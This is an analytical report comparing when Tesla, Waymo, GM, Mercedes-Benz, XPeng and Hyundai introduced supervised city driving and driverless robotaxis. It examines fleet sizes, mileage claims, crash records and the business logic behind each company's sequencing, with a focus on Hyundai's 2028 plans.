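On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix. Within two weeks, Tesla sent a small group of customers the first version of its city-driving software, which they had to supervise. Six years later, Tesla also runs driverless taxis, but Waymo still doesn't sell driver assistance.

The table compares Hyundai with these two and three other carmakers. The first column of dates covers only Level 2++ systems, so it excludes highway systems.

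| Company | First supervised city driving on sale | First driverless public rides | Do the two share hardware and software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | October 2020 for selected customers, November 2022 for all North American buyers | January 2026, Austin | Largely |
| Waymo | None | October 2020, Phoenix | No personal car |
| General Motors | None | February 2022, San Francisco (service since closed) | No |
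| Mercedes-Benz | 2025, China | Robotaxis planned with partners | Partly, in the plans |
| XPeng | September 2022, Guangzhou | Trials planned for 2026 | Largely, in the plans |
| Hyundai | Second half of 2028 | December 2026, Las Vegas | No |

### Tesla

Tesla's customers had driver assistance on city streets more than five years before its taxis ran without an employee on board. In February 2026 the company made FSD (Supervised) available only by subscription, at $99 a month. Its taxi service had opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla began taking those employees out of some cars in January 2026, but the Austin fleet did not appear to be fully autonomous until August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). By December Tesla was offering driverless rides in five Texas cities and three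 in Florida, according to TechSpot. Both states restrict automated cars less than most.

Tesla's driverless service started about as small as Motional's. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). About 15 taxis would have covered that distance in the six months since January, at the 50,000 miles a year per taxi assumed earlier for Motional. The total then grew rapidly, reaching 1 million miles in early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and about 3.1 million by 18 October, according to a machine-written brief from the Chinese technology site DoNews.

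The 10 million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced on 2 December are harder to interpret. If all of them were driverless, the fleet must have averaged over a million miles a week since mid-October. Its best week until then was 558,000 miles, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The fleet was growing fast enough for the higher average to be possible, but Tesla may well have included supervised miles.

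The number of cars is also uncertain. Kothari cites a count of more than 1,300 vehicles from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public data and sightings, but far fewer may be at work on a given day. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had 34 cars to cover its new Houston area in October. A month earlier, Lambert (2026) had reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that only eight cars were active in Austin over a week. Eight cars could not have driven much of the 2.1 million miles that Tesla added between early September and mid-October, so either that count missed many cars or the fleet grew enormously within weeks.

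Tesla's newest taxi, the two-seat Cybercab, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It began carrying the public in limited areas of Austin on 3 September 2026. Federal standards generally require all three features, and Tesla had not announced an exemption, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026). Tesla seems to have certified the car itself, and the regulator is reviewing how it did so. Kothari reports that the Cybercab now runs in Austin and Dallas and will reach Miami on 10 December. TechSpot says the general public cannot yet use the car, but this is probably a mistake unless it refers to buying one.

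Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla says private buyers may get the Cybercab by the end of 2026. The car has no controls, so an owner could not supervise it and would be unable to use it until Tesla offered Level 4 driving to private owners.

### Tesla's safety record

DoNews reports that Tesla's robotaxis injured nobody and set off no airbags in those 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If the taxis were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of no injury crashes would be e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000. That is encouraging, provided that Tesla counted correctly and chose a fair benchmark. The distance is still too short to judge serious injuries, because human drivers in Waymo's areas would be expected to have fewer than one such crash over that distance.

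Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight Cybercab crashes in federal records, four in driverless cars and four in supervised cars fitted with controls. Tesla's robotaxis overall have had more than 40 incidents. Many were trivial, such as a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph, and in at least one, another driver hit the Tesla from behind. One Austin crash at 5 mph led to a minor injury and a hospital visit. Loynds does not specify whether that car was driverless, so the crash does not necessarily contradict Tesla's claim.

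Five of the crashes happened while a remote operator was in control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, stresses that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. This is because the data come from crash reports, which leave out takeovers that went well, so they can't be used to work out how often remote driving fails.

These takeovers go further than the remote assistance that Motional uses. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that the takeovers cast doubt on whether the taxis are Level 4. The answer depends on whether operators only move cars that have already stopped safely or also have to rescue cars from danger.

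Tesla's customers have far more crashes in total than its taxis. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the first nine months of 2026, 414 of them away from highways. That is more than two and a half times as many as a year earlier. Much of the increase must come from heavier use, though Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage. Customers drive thousands of times as far as the taxis, so the higher total does not show that FSD (Supervised) is more dangerous per mile.

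### Waymo

Waymo chose to skip driver assistance. In 2013, when it was still a project inside Google, it tried a supervised highway system on employees and filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. The project responded by dropping that product, giving up on personal cars and concentrating on vehicles that need no driver. Hyundai will face the same problem of driver attention in 2028.

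Waymo is now the largest robotaxi company in the United States. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports that it had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, served 15 cities and gave more than half a million paid rides a week. That is about 18 rides per car each day. Its cars averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, seven times Tesla's best week. Tesla passed Waymo in Austin, driving 438,000 miles in one October week to Waymo's 406,000, but Lambert points out that the Waymo figure was an average from the spring. Waymo also has much stronger evidence of safety than Tesla, including an independent study that found 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

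Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The first target would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, which looks very ambitious.

A large fleet is not necessarily profitable. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The earlier example of Motional's costs assumed that 40% of miles were empty. At 50%, the income in that example falls from $1.13 a mile to 94 cents, less than the $1.08 a mile it costs to run the taxi with one remote employee for every three cars.

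In April 2025 Waymo and Toyota reached a preliminary agreement to explore using Waymo's technology in personal cars. They do not appear to have announced a model, a price or a date since then. A personal car with Waymo's technology would lack the advantages of a managed fleet, so it might suit a rich commuter in Phoenix long before it suited Toyota's usual customers.

### General Motors

Like Hyundai, General Motors put driverless robotaxis on the street first, so it is the most useful comparison among the carmakers. Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, and GM has never sold supervised city driving.

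GM's driver assistance stays mostly on highways. Super Cruise, launched in 2017, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that GM has mapped, while a camera checks that they are watching the road. By October 2025 GM offered it on 23 models and about 600,000 miles of road in North America. In 2021 GM announced a successor called Ultra Cruise, which was supposed to launch in 2023 and handle 95% of driving, including on city streets. GM, which also had a driverless taxi, dropped this Level 2++ system before it reached customers.

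In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, GM's subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. After spending more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, GM stopped funding it in December 2024 and moved the technical work to personal cars.

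Hyundai had made the opposite decision about Motional earlier that year.

GM's next product will be an eyes-off highway system, due in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV that costs well over $100,000. The car will use lidar as well as radar and cameras. Hyundai plans to offer customers a city-driving system that same year, but drivers will have to supervise it.

### Mercedes-Benz and XPeng

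Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system before it sold a Level 2++ one. Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away in slow motorway traffic, reached German customers in 2022 and parts of the United States a year later. Demand was weak and the equipment was expensive, and Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in 2026.

Mercedes turned to MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2++ system for city streets. It went on sale in China in 2025 with software from Momenta, a Chinese supplier. The US version uses Nvidia's software. In January 2026 Mercedes announced a US price of $3,950 for three years, with sales to start that year. The first car to offer the system, the electric CLA, has ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors but no lidar. Mercedes also plans S-Class robotaxis, with Nvidia and Uber among its partners.

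Mercedes and Nvidia agreed in June 2020 to develop a new computer system for cars from 2024, and the first, the CLA, arrived in 2025. A rich and experienced carmaker therefore needed about five years. Hyundai is allowing about two and a half from Park Min-woo's arrival to its first Level 2++ car. It should be faster because it can use software that Nvidia has already developed with Mercedes, but the comparison makes 2028 look like a tight schedule that started late.

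XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, released a supervised city-driving system in Guangzhou in September 2022 and extended it across China in 2024. In May 2025 it brought the system to a version of its small Mona M03 saloon that has no lidar and cost 129,800 yuan, then about $18,000. In November 2025 XPeng announced that it would begin trials of robotaxis, also without lidar, in Guangzhou in 2026 and sell a version with similar hardware to private buyers. Its plan resembles Tesla's, but its cars are cheaper and drive mostly in China.

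### What the order depends on

Companies have introduced driverless taxis and supervised city driving in both orders, so neither has to come first. Waymo, GM and Hyundai introduced driverless taxis first, while Tesla, XPeng and Mercedes introduced supervised city driving first.

The order seems to depend more on whether one system serves both products. Tesla first released its software to customers who supervised it, and removed the human years later. XPeng is following the same path. A shared system would be expected to produce this order, because supervised software can go on sale before it is good enough to drive alone. At GM and Hyundai, a separate company developed the taxi with its own sensors and software, so the taxi did not have to wait for the personal car. Six companies are too few to prove a rule, and they copy each other, but the pattern is consistent with these engineering differences.

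Tesla is the best test of The Korea Daily's explanation because its Model Y taxis and its customers' cars are so alike. The taxi came five years after the customer product, and sensor differences cannot explain that gap. But Tesla had to restrict the taxi much as Motional did. The taxi started in one city. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September the Cybercab still could not use highways, which made one passenger's ten-minute trip take 70 minutes. It also had an 11 p.m. curfew in Austin, which Tesla has since lifted. Loynds connects the curfew with the lack of lidar, but Motional's cars have five lidars and stop at 10 p.m.

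The restricted area is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation, because two companies with very different sensors and amounts of data both needed one to remove the driver. It explains how Motional could launch a small Level 4 service without first solving city driving everywhere.

The other limits (price, liability and sensors) make Level 2++ cars harder for any company to sell profitably, but they did not make XPeng, Tesla or Mercedes wait until 2028. XPeng has to fit the system into an $18,000 car. Tesla has kept selling FSD (Supervised) while it appeals the $243 million Autopilot verdict. Mercedes has the same supplier as Hyundai and a reputation for safety to protect. Lidar has become cheap enough that Hyundai could choose a design with or without it.

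### The best defence of Hyundai's date

Hyundai may be late because its rivals started earlier. Tesla was collecting data from customers' cars long before 2020, and Mercedes chose Nvidia in that year. Lee reports that Korea trails China by around two years in automated driving, largely because of strict domestic rules and a shortage of driving data. If so, the cause lies in Hyundai's own decisions and home market, and it would have been late even if Motional did not exist.

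Korean rules also explain less of Hyundai's delay than they seem to. Hyundai sells a large share of its cars in the United States, where it needs no approval for a supervised system and where Motional has tested for years. Tesla has offered FSD (Supervised) in South Korea since November 2025 on cars built in the United States, where Hyundai also has factories, in Alabama and Georgia.

A better defence is that Tesla accepted risks that Hyundai should refuse. Tesla gave customers unfinished software and corrected it on public roads. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 US cars because the software could, for example, roll through stop signs or go straight through a junction from a turn-only lane. Waiting to avoid such faults is reasonable. But the defence is less convincing when Hyundai is compared with Mercedes. It would also be more convincing if Hyundai were holding back a finished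 system for further tests, but under the company's own timetable, engineers will be improving Atria AI's basic functions until the end of 2027.

XPeng could concentrate on China, while a Hyundai model may have to meet Korean, American and European rules. That slows a worldwide launch but does not prevent a local one. Mercedes started in China with one supplier and chose another for the United States. Hyundai could have done something similar, though it would have had to maintain two systems, which it already plans to do.

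Of these replies, the late start carries the most weight, though it does not make 2028 an unavoidable date for Hyundai.

### What each order gains and risks

Selling supervised driving first brings in subscription revenue and driving recordings from many places. But it also means making promises about hardware in cars that customers already own, whereas a taxi company can retire an old computer along with the taxi. In January 2025, Elon Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for FSD, so that those cars could drive unsupervised.

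Starting with taxis gives a company direct evidence of how its software drives without a human driver. But the company must spend for years with little income, and one crash can stop the business. Cruise, which ran a driverless service, lost its permits and its owner's support within 15 months of the San Francisco crash. Motional is at least as exposed, because it runs driverless cars in one city and depends on one main investor.

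Mercedes and Hyundai get to city streets sooner by buying Nvidia's software, but their competitors can buy it too. GM started with highways, which avoids much of the difficulty of city streets and has been popular, but this gives GM little experience with left turns and double-parked cars unless it can reuse what Cruise learned.

Hyundai is backing more options than any of them. It is paying for Motional's software and Atria AI while also buying software from Nvidia. Stumpf reports that it also plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, Motional's competitor in Las Vegas. If Waymo wins that market, Hyundai will still sell the cars, but as a supplier to a company that owns the software, the position Atria AI is supposed to help it avoid.
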